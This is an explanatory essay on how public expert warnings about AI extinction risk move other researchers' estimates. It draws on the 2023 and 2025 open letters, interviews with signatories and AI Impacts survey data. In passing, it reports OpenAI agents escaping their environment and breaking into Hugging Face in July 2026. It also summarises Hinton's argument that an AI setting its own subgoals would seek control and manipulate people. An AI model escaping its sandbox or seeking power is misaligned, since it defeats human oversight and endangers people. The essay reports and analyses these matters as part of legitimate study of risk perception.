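# How expert statements of concern move other researchers' risk estimates

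## What it means for a warning to move an expert

An expert statement of concern is a public warning by recognised researchers that work in their own field could cause serious harm. Molecular biologists issued one about recombinant DNA in 1974, and climate scientists, AI researchers and synthetic biologists have issued others since. These warnings mostly address governments and the public, but they also reach colleagues, who decide which experiments to run, which students to take on and what to tell officials who ask for advice. How far a warning moves colleagues, and by what means, is a question for the economics of information, social psychology and research on public opinion. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI, because researchers there have been willing to give numerical estimates of the risks they fear.

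Suppose an AI researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that this was the median answer among the 1,321 researchers who answered that question in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. She then learns that a colleague she respects, such as Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an interview in which Irving gave roughly that figure. Should she raise her own estimate, and if so, by how much?

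She might first suspect that she and Irving are answering different questions. Irving attached no time horizon to his figure. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whom Klainerman also lists, reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. She also already knows that her field disagrees. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 100%. She would therefore expect some researchers to say 50%, but she may not have known that Irving was one of them.

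### Some terms

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. The researcher's 5% is a credence, and since the claim concerns a harm, it is also a risk estimate. If she goes to 20% because of who Irving is, without checking his reasons, she is deferring to him. Deference can lower an estimate as well as raise it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as saying in 2024 that he thought the risk was "more than 50 percent". But he has given 10 to 20% as the figure that takes into account the opinions of the people he knows.

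Social proof is cruder than deference because it depends only on how many people hold a belief. A doctoral student who signs an open letter because a thousand people have already signed it is treating the number of believers as a reason to believe. Herding describes a group whose members converge because they copy one another, not because each has found evidence. If the head of a laboratory puts the risk at 10% over lunch and all nine of her staff say 10% that afternoon, a pollster will record ten experts who agree, but their answers reflect only one expert's judgment.

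In an information cascade, each person has sensible reasons to copy the people before them. Suppose the third reviewer of a grant proposal has doubts but approves it anyway, reasoning that the two reviewers who approved it before him must have had grounds. The fourth reviewer sees three approvals, but the third carries no information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, define social learning as the updating of beliefs from watching others. They conclude that it can efficiently pool what a group knows, but can also stop the group from learning more when a cascade forms.

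Backlash occurs when a warning makes colleagues less concerned, or more hostile to the concern, than they would have been without it. For example, a researcher might read a letter about extinction, dismiss it as hype and lower their risk estimate from 5% to 2%. A critic's attack on the letter doesn't count as backlash if he was already equally dismissive of the concern. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) formally defined backlash and tested for it in three survey experiments, two on the online labour market Mechanical Turk and one on a nationally representative sample. They found none, even under conditions that theory suggests should favour it. Their subjects had no professional stake in the issue, unlike scientists whose own field is the target of a warning, so backlash among experts remains possible but would need separate evidence.

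### Four routes from a warning to a colleague

Some warnings contain an argument or a fact that colleagues did not have. In 2024, biologists explained why immune systems might fail to recognise mirror-image bacteria, which was new to most of their readers. If a warning persuades people by informing them, an anonymous version should persuade about as well. Colleagues who already knew the argument should not change their risk estimates. Those who do should be able to give the reason, and should change back if somebody finds a flaw in it.

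An expert's risk estimate can also move people when it comes without an argument, because the expert's belief is itself evidence. The expert may have seen unpublished results, or have a sense of how systems fail that is hard to put into writing. Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, where he looks for ways its safety methods can fail. In September 2026 he put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes Hubinger and others who spoke up that month as "the people doing the work", which is the usual reason for deferring to them. When researchers defer in this way, their estimates move closer together, but the reasons they give stay the same. The effect should be stronger when the person giving the warning has inside access, or loses money or standing by speaking. It should be weak when everyone already knew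 that person was alarmed, because colleagues had already taken it into account.

A warning can also make concern respectable. A researcher may have worried for years and kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk published in May 2023, was aimed at such people. The organisers kept it to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about particulars could all sign, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Its stated purposes were to overcome the difficulty of voicing severe concerns and to create common knowledge of how many experts share them, so that each worried expert knows the others are worried and knows that the others know it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same motive for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026),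 in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research. A warning that works this way changes what people say under their own names and what they suppose their colleagues think, but it should hardly change their anonymous answers.

Finally, a warning can draw attention to a question that colleagues had neglected. The 5% may have been a quick placeholder. Once she thinks about it properly, she could land at 15% or at 1%, so we can't predict the direction of the change from increased attention alone. We can expect more reading, more papers, and more people who bring the subject up without prompting. Open survey questions can measure the last of these. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about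 the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". That result is compatible with a median of 5%, because a person can give a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe when asked for a number and still worry more about something else.

Real warnings combine these routes. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers spoke more mildly to the press than to him. One post drew 24 million views, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) credits it with prompting others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak. By 10 September Paul Christiano, a long-established AI safety researcher, had said that he now saw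 "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Two days is little time to weigh a new argument, so the speed fits better with people who already held the view and found they could now say it, though proving that would require their private estimates from the week before.

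### What can change, and what can stay put

Coxon's remark about the press separates a researcher's private credence, the probability she would bet on, from her stated credence, the one she gives a reporter, a committee or a survey. Nobody observes private credence directly, and anonymous surveys come closest to it. Anonymity does not reliably produce higher estimates, and it may matter less than who answers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower averages than the survey in the post.

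Support for safety work is a judgement about where money and people should go, and it need not follow a person's risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% can both sign a statement calling it a global priority, because even a 2% chance of extinction is serious. A signature therefore sets only a loose lower limit on the signer's estimate. A researcher whose estimate has just tripled may also oppose more safety funding because she thinks the existing programmes are useless. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) used survey experiments on the public and on political elites to test whether changing one attitude changes related ones. It did not necessarily do so, even among people whose opinions fit together neatly.

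Researchers' choice of topic depends on their skills, grants, supervisors and whether the problem looks solvable, as well as on their beliefs about risk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a first-hand account by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who seem to live as before. Whether someone leaves a job is also a poor gauge of what they believe, since Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, yet both warned of extinction in the same month.

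Hiring tracks researchers' risk estimates even less closely. A donor can fund twenty safety posts in a year when no researcher changes her mind, and a department whose professors have become worried may have no money to hire anyone. Hiring and topic choice also lag behind stated estimates, which can change overnight. A doctoral student who changes direction after a warning may publish nothing on the new subject for two or three years.

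### What each kind of study can show about cause

A randomised experiment gives the firmest evidence that a warning caused a change. The experimenter shows the warning to some people, chosen at random, and not to others, so the two groups differ, on average, in nothing else. A famous warning has already reached everybody, so experimenters have to use something new or invented. Tankard and Paluck used an invented expert panel opinion shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, one group read that a favourable ruling was very likely, and the other read that it was very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling became more accepting and thought other people were more accepting too.

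A panel, in which the same people answer the same questions over time, comes next. It shows who moved and in which direction, but does not compare them with people who never heard the warning. Tankard and Paluck also ran a panel, with 1,063 people in five waves around the actual ruling. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports that perceived norms moved towards support for same-sex marriage but personal attitudes did not, whereas the experiment had moved both. An experiment can thus show what a message can do when people read it carefully and answer straight afterwards, yet overstate the effect of a real announcement on people who are busy with other things. The panel result is also a clear example of an authoritative statement making a view more respectable without changing private opinion.

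A repeated cross-section asks the same question of a fresh sample each time. Most surveys of AI researchers have been of this type. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes one such series, which began in 2016 and continued in 2022, 2023 and 2024. This design can show how views in the field changed, but not whether any individual's view changed, because people enter and leave the field between rounds. If worried young researchers arrive and optimistic older ones retire, average concern rises even if nobody has been persuaded. Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* reports that polls of fresh samples showed Americans growing more accepting of same-sex marriage, while a study that surveyed the same 1,294 people more than once suggested that individual feelings had not necessarily shifted.

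Asking people whether a warning changed their mind is the easiest way to measure its effect, but also the worst. Graham and Coppock (2021) showed that people often report their current attitude instead of how much it has changed. In their main example, a pollster in 2017 asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct had made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, and 29% said "more likely". Moore's supporters were probably using the question to express their support, since hardly anyone believes that the allegations won him so much of it. In the same way, a researcher who has worried about AI since 2015 may tell an interviewer that the 2023 letters made her more worried. Graham and Coppock propose asking instead what the person's attitude would have been had they never learned the information. Questions about change get the direction of an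 effect wrong far more often than this version does, and this result still holds after the corrections in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*.

All of these designs suffer to some degree from selection effects, because people who sign, answer or attend differ from those who do not. About 180 people came to the Harvard talk on AI extinction that Kestin and Soares studied, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after it. Their median estimate before the talk was already around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. Open letters are harder to assess because a list of signatures doesn't show how many people read the text and declined to sign. Selection also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments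 may have made the others worry, or they may have sought out the arguments because they were already worried. A warning can also change who is left to survey. For example, a survey of Anthropic's staff in October 2026 would no longer have included Coxon.

The other persistent problem is that events can coincide with a warning, and only randomisation deals with this properly. In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development work in response. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing on 15 September, attributed the sudden public alarm to both incidents and warnings (Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). The break-in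 could have frightened researchers directly. It could also have prompted some of the warnings, in which case the warnings and the shift in opinion would have a common cause.

Good panel data do not remove this difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute closed the ninth round of its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) on 10 June 2026 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). A change in estimates between that round and one at the end of the year could reflect the break-in, the employees' statement, Coxon's posts or several new models. An analyst can narrow down the cause by asking about dangers that the break-in is relevant to but the warning does not mention. If estimates of AI-driven hacking rose after September as much as estimates of extinction did, the break-in is the more likely cause.

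## The AI letters of 2023 and 2025: who signed, who refused and why

Between March 2023 and October 2025, AI researchers signed three widely reported warnings, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to give his own. The lists of signatories are public, and some signatories had discussed the same dangers in print years earlier, so we can check who changed their mind and, in a few cases, ask why.

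### Three statements and a resignation

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Newspapers were covering the letter a week later. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

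Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 pause letter after consulting several heads of AI organisations and two prominent academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio founded the Mila research institute in Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a standard AI textbook. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when asked to sign. By 31 March more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. Somebody shared the letter on social media before its release date, and others maliciously added the names of people who had not agreed to sign. The institute then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. The public could sign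 too, and the total passed 50,000 within two months.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, was not on the list. He left Google that spring to speak openly about the risks, as Matuschak (2023) notes in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*. The news broke on 1 May, and Hinton explained he had not wanted to criticise Google or its competitors publicly while he worked there.

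On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or any particular law, so employees of the companies that the March letter would have restrained could sign it without opposing their employers' plans, as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind did. The advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists hundreds of other signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Google's former research director Peter Norvig.

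The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that development can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A context paragraph listed their concerns, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000. These totals show how far the statement spread among the public, but they are weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers.

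### What moved Bengio and Hinton

Bengio's change of mind is unusually well documented. In a 2018 interview, the author Martin Ford asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligent AI. Bengio replied that he was not concerned, and that such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now", according to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that he signed the pause letter on 29 March 2023.

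He gave his reason a week later. Matuschak quotes him as saying that an "unexpected acceleration" in AI had changed his opinion, and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year before. This fits his 2018 objection, which was about the methods of the day and so allowed for him to change his mind if they improved enough.

New arguments explain the timing less well. Bengio was already answering a version of the argument for concern in 2018, and in September 2019 he joined Russell and LeCun in a public discussion of whether AI threatened humanity's existence, so he knew the case at least three years before he signed. The arguments could still have mattered. To worry about losing control of AI in the near future, a person has to believe both that very capable machines are close and that they would be hard to control. Bengio could have accepted much of the second claim years before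 progress persuaded him of the first.

Colleagues may also have influenced Bengio. He signed a month before Hinton spoke publicly, so Hinton's public warning cannot have prompted him to sign, but private conversations with Hinton or Russell could have. Bengio's later statements don't sound like deference. In May 2023 he told the Financial Times that disagreement among experts meant they did not know whether AI could be dangerous, and that this ignorance was a reason for protection. He was using his colleagues' disagreement to argue for a policy, without adopting anyone's estimate. Later that year he put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%. He had spent weeks asking people to convince him that he need not worry, and reported that nobody had succeeded.

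Hinton also gave progress as his reason. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. At a conference that month he explained why such machines would be dangerous. Sooner or later someone will let an AI system set its own subgoals, and the system will probably work out that gaining control is a good one because it helps achieve almost anything else. If the system is much smarter than people, it can manipulate them into acting for it, so it would not need to operate machinery itself.

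Russell had made a related argument in Ford's 2018 book, so the new element was again how soon the problem might arise. In February 2024 Hinton suggested that governments work with a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. The only visible effect of colleagues' opinions on Hinton's own estimate has been to lower it, from above 50% to between 10 and 20%.

Both men are explaining their own changes of mind, and people are poor judges of why they changed their minds. If they are right, the letters were partly a response to developments that every AI researcher could see. A colleague who became worried in April 2023 might have been reacting to Bengio's signature or to GPT-4, which had come out two weeks before the letter. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed the field in mid-2022 and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the later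 survey, notes that the launch of ChatGPT, both letters and several government initiatives all fell in or around that interval.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), questioned early signatories directly for a course paper, *Why They're Worried*. They emailed those who had public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Some respondents filled in a form instead of giving an interview. Respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

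Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the 2023 letter would lead to a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University signed despite thinking the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand, decided that on average the letter matched what he believed.

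Those who signed did so mainly because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. He said they would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious in a race that none of them could leave on its own. Baeza-Yates signed partly because the best-known signatories were likely to attract public attention. This resembles social proof, but their names persuaded him that the letter would be effective, and he still thought its reasons were wrong.

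When Struckman and Kupiec asked what worried them about AI, many talked about the present or the near future. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Rosman feared that criminals would clone voices for fake kidnapping calls, and that mass unemployment would leave many people with no stake in society. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about military use. Winfield was angry about how companies treat the low-paid workers abroad who moderate online content. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

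The study doesn't establish what share of the 50,000 signatories thought like this. Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. The interviews also took place in April and May 2023, after critics had mocked the letter as science fiction for weeks, which could have led some signatories to play down its more dramatic passages. Their answers were not necessarily final either. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the students in late April that a powerful system might optimise exactly what its designers asked for and produce something they never wanted. He later signed the extinction statement.

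Even so, the interviews show that the March list is not a count of researchers who feared extinction. Gary Marcus of New York University also signed the pause letter, though he had told Ford in 2018 that the chance of AI escaping human control any time soon was "pretty low".

The May statement mentions extinction, so a signature on it is better evidence of what a signatory thinks about that risk, but the signatories' estimates still vary widely. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind put her chance of dying from AI before 2100 at roughly 20%. Safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most people would die in that period. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave an estimate above 80%. All three were willing to give a number in public, and signatories with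 very low estimates have less reason to do so.

A signature shows that a named person was willing, on a given date, to be associated with a warning in front of colleagues and employers. It does not show what that person believed a year earlier, so a list of signatures is not evidence that anyone changed their mind unless it is paired with an older record, as in Bengio's case. A missing name is even less informative. Hinton did not sign in March because of his job, and other researchers shared the letter's caution but disliked its proposal.

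### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

A letter can also change what researchers believe about each other. Suppose 36 out of 100 researchers privately think an AI catastrophe is plausible, but half of them keep quiet because they believe hardly anyone agrees. Then a letter appears with hundreds of respected signatories. The 18 silent researchers realise they have company and begin to speak, so the number of openly worried researchers doubles from 18 to 36. An anonymous survey would find 36% both before and after the letter.

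Whether this happened depends on how wrong researchers were about their colleagues' views beforehand, which one survey measured. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT and all of the letters. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of controversial claims, then predicted what percentage of active researchers in the field would agree. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

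Among those who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. On average, respondents had predicted 37%, according to the published version by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023). As a group, then, they were almost exactly right about how common this worry was. They did much worse on other questions:

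| Claim | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

This weakens the idea that the letters revealed a large body of hidden concern. If researchers already knew that about a third of their colleagues took catastrophe seriously, a letter had little average error to correct. A letter could have corrected more on the social effects of automation, where the table shows that concern or excitement was more common than people supposed.

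The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong. Across the whole survey, individual predictions typically missed by about 20 percentage points, and the respondents who said they were completely confident did worst. A researcher who thought only 10% of her colleagues were worried could have learned something from the letters. One who guessed 70% was already too high, and a long list of names would probably have made his error worse, because a list shows how many people signed but not how many declined. Researchers might also all guess correctly without knowing that others had. A young researcher might know that a third of the field is worried and still suppose that her reviewers don't take the subject seriously. Michael and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which early-career researchers avoid topics they consider important because they expect the community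 not to value that work. A public statement can help with this problem even where a survey finds no average error.

The match between 36% and 37% may be misleading, because the 37% is a prediction about all active researchers in the field, while the 36% comes from the few who answered. Those respondents were disproportionately American, and most followed the field on Twitter, so the true figure for the field could be different. Some respondents also complained about the question, saying they would have agreed to something milder than nuclear war. "Plausible" can mean anything from barely possible to fairly likely. In fact, 23% of respondents thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would do more good than harm.

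### The critics and the replies

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was the best-known opponent of the pause letter. On 7 April 2023 he said that calling for a delay in research struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism". He favoured regulating products that reach the public, but thought regulating research would only reduce the knowledge needed to make the technology safer. The Future of Life Institute had already partly answered this in its FAQs, where it said that the pause would apply only to the few companies able to train models larger than GPT-4 and that other AI research could continue. That does not fully answer his objection, since the largest models might be the ones safety researchers most need to study.

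LeCun also rejected the danger itself, as he had for years. He told Ford in 2018 that the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone, not intelligence, and in 2019 he denied that the risk of building an existential threat by accident was high. Hinton's argument about subgoals is a direct reply to the first point. He argues that a system would not need to want power for its own sake, because power would help it achieve its other goals. The two men disagree about how AI systems will behave when they pursue goals, and a list of signatures has no bearing on that question.

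Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. On 29 March 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They were more worried about people relying on inaccurate tools, a few companies gathering power, and security flaws in products already on sale. Two days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded, objecting to the way the pause letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. They argued that the harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems now, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers.

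Institutions also objected after the extinction statement. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms and helps technology companies dominate the debate about regulation. In July the British Computer Society organised a counter-letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity.

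When critics said the Future of Life Institute was neglecting present harms, it replied that people can worry about present harms and future risks at the same time. It said it took harms such as discrimination, misinformation, job losses and environmental damage seriously, and pointed to its support for regulation that deals with them. It answered the complaint that it was feeding hype by saying that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. The interviews with signatories partly support the institute on the first point, since Winfield's anger about low-paid moderators and Vardi's fear of phishing would have fitted easily into the critics' statements. But the interviews also support the critics, who could fairly ask why a letter signed by people with these concerns gave so much space to other ones.

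Very little of this opposition counts as backlash. LeCun had dismissed the danger at least five years before the pause letter, and Gebru and her co-authors had set out their own priorities in 2021. The letters gave them an occasion to restate these views and a specific proposal to attack. The counter-letter is harder to classify. It would not have existed without the warnings, but its 1,300 signatories may have been just as unconcerned in 2022. Its list of names, like those on the letters it answered, does not show whether anyone had changed their mind.

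Talk of extinction could still have caused a backlash among researchers who were mildly worried at first. Identifying them would have required knowing their views from before March 2023. The closest evidence is that some signatories of the pause letter began to hedge within days, as the institute acknowledged, but they may have been clarifying what they had always thought.

### New names or the same ones in 2025?

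The most prominent scientists on the 2025 statement had mostly signed at least one of the 2023 texts. Bengio and Russell had signed both, as had Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, and Hinton had signed the second. The four leading scientists whom the Future of Life Institute named among the 2025 signatories were Bengio, Russell, Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. Journalists noticed the repetition. The Decoder titled its article *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, and BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* describes the statement as "yet another open letter".

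Many of the new signatories came from outside AI, including Prince Harry, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the singer Kate Bush. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That breadth could matter a good deal to politicians, but it gives machine-learning researchers almost no evidence about how likely extinction is, because the signatories from outside AI have no special knowledge of how AI systems behave.

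Bengio's and Hinton's signatures also give colleagues little reason to change their risk estimates, since everyone in the field already knew that both men were alarmed. The signatures do show that both now supported a much stronger policy. In March 2023 Bengio had asked for a six-month delay, and by October 2025 he wanted an indefinite ban with two conditions for lifting it. A person can come to support a stronger policy without becoming more pessimistic, for instance by losing faith in voluntary restraint.

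Some current researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too. Their signatures may be more informative, because they have seen more of the technology than outsiders have and were asking governments to forbid something that several of their employers say they want to build. But some may have been worried for a long time and had also signed in May 2023. Finding out whether concern spread among AI researchers would require removing the celebrities and the general public from all three lists, matching the remaining names, and checking which of the new signatories had been invited to sign before and declined.

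## Surveys of AI researchers before and after the warnings

Finding out whether the 2023 letters moved researchers who never signed them requires asking the field the same questions before and after. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, asked AI researchers the same questions from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and again from 5 to 24 October 2023, about six months after the pause letter and four months after the extinction statement. It did not plan the surveys as a test of the letters, and the published results do not separate respondents who had read the letters from those who had not. Still, if the letters had alarmed a large part of the field, the second survey should show it.

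### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

In 2022 Grace and colleagues invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 people, or 17%, responded. In 2023 they invited everyone they could reach from those two conferences, three others and a journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents in 2023 received $50 or an equivalent reward for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

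Two kinds of question dealt with catastrophe. For the first, respondents assumed that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second kind did not assume HLMI. Respondents gave a probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant limited the cause to human inability to control advanced AI, and another, new in 2023, limited the period to the next 100 years. Each person who finished the survey saw the first question and one version of the second.

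### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both years, the same as in AI Impacts' first survey in 2016. But the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

The median held steady, but in 2022 it was close to being higher. That year 48% of respondents answered 10% or above, so another two in every hundred would have raised the median to 10%. In 2023 it would have taken another twelve. Such medians tend to stay the same because people answer in round numbers, so many respondents can change their answers before the median moves. A researcher can also become far more worried, going from 20% to 50%, without affecting the median.

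Answers to the direct questions did not show the same fall. The mean probability respondents gave that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. When the question specified loss of control, the mean was 20.5% and then 19.4%. The medians stayed at 5% and 10%. Part of the gap between the two kinds of question probably comes from their format. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to take probability from the good ones to add it to the worst, while someone giving a single number does not have to consider the alternatives. This could explain why the direct answers were higher, but not why they barely changed while the five-outcome answers fell.

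Researchers did change their forecasts of how fast AI would progress. The combined forecast for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, but by 2023 it had moved to 2047. The surveys could therefore detect a large change in opinion, and researchers clearly responded to something between the last two rounds. Bengio and Hinton both gave faster progress as their reason for becoming alarmed. Their colleagues also came to expect faster progress, but on average they did not become more worried about its consequences.

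Support for safety work also rose, but mostly before the letters. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority. By 2022 the figure was 68%, and in 2023 it was 70%. Stuart Russell had described in 2014 the problem that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents rated this problem as more important and harder in 2022 than in 2016. The 2023 letters cannot have caused the changes recorded by the summer of 2022.

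### How large a rise the surveys could have missed

Two random samples from an unchanged population will rarely give exactly the same percentage. The standard error measures how far apart they typically fall by chance. For the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome, 559 people answered in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) ≈ 0.023,

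or 2.3 percentage points. By the usual convention, a difference has to be about twice the standard error before we treat it as real, which here means about 4.5 points. If the letters had raised the share by 4 points and nothing else had happened, an analyst would probably have reported no change. In a population of 20,000 authors, roughly the size of the 2023 mailing list, that would be 800 people who had newly come to see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. For the surveys to catch a rise four times out of five, it would have to be about 6.5 points.

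The same calculation for three other questions gives similar limits:

| Question | 2022 | 2023 | Smallest change that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome | 48% | 38% | 4.5 points |
| Mean probability that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% | 3.8 points |
| Mean probability of the same through loss of control | 20.5% | 19.4% | 4.5 points |
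| Wanted more priority for safety research | 68% | 70% | 6.2 points |

Only the first row shows a change larger than its limit. The fall of 10 points is more than four standard errors, and allowing for sampling error, the true fall could be between about 5.5 and 14.5 points. Sampling error therefore can't have masked a rise on that question, but differences between the two groups of respondents could have.

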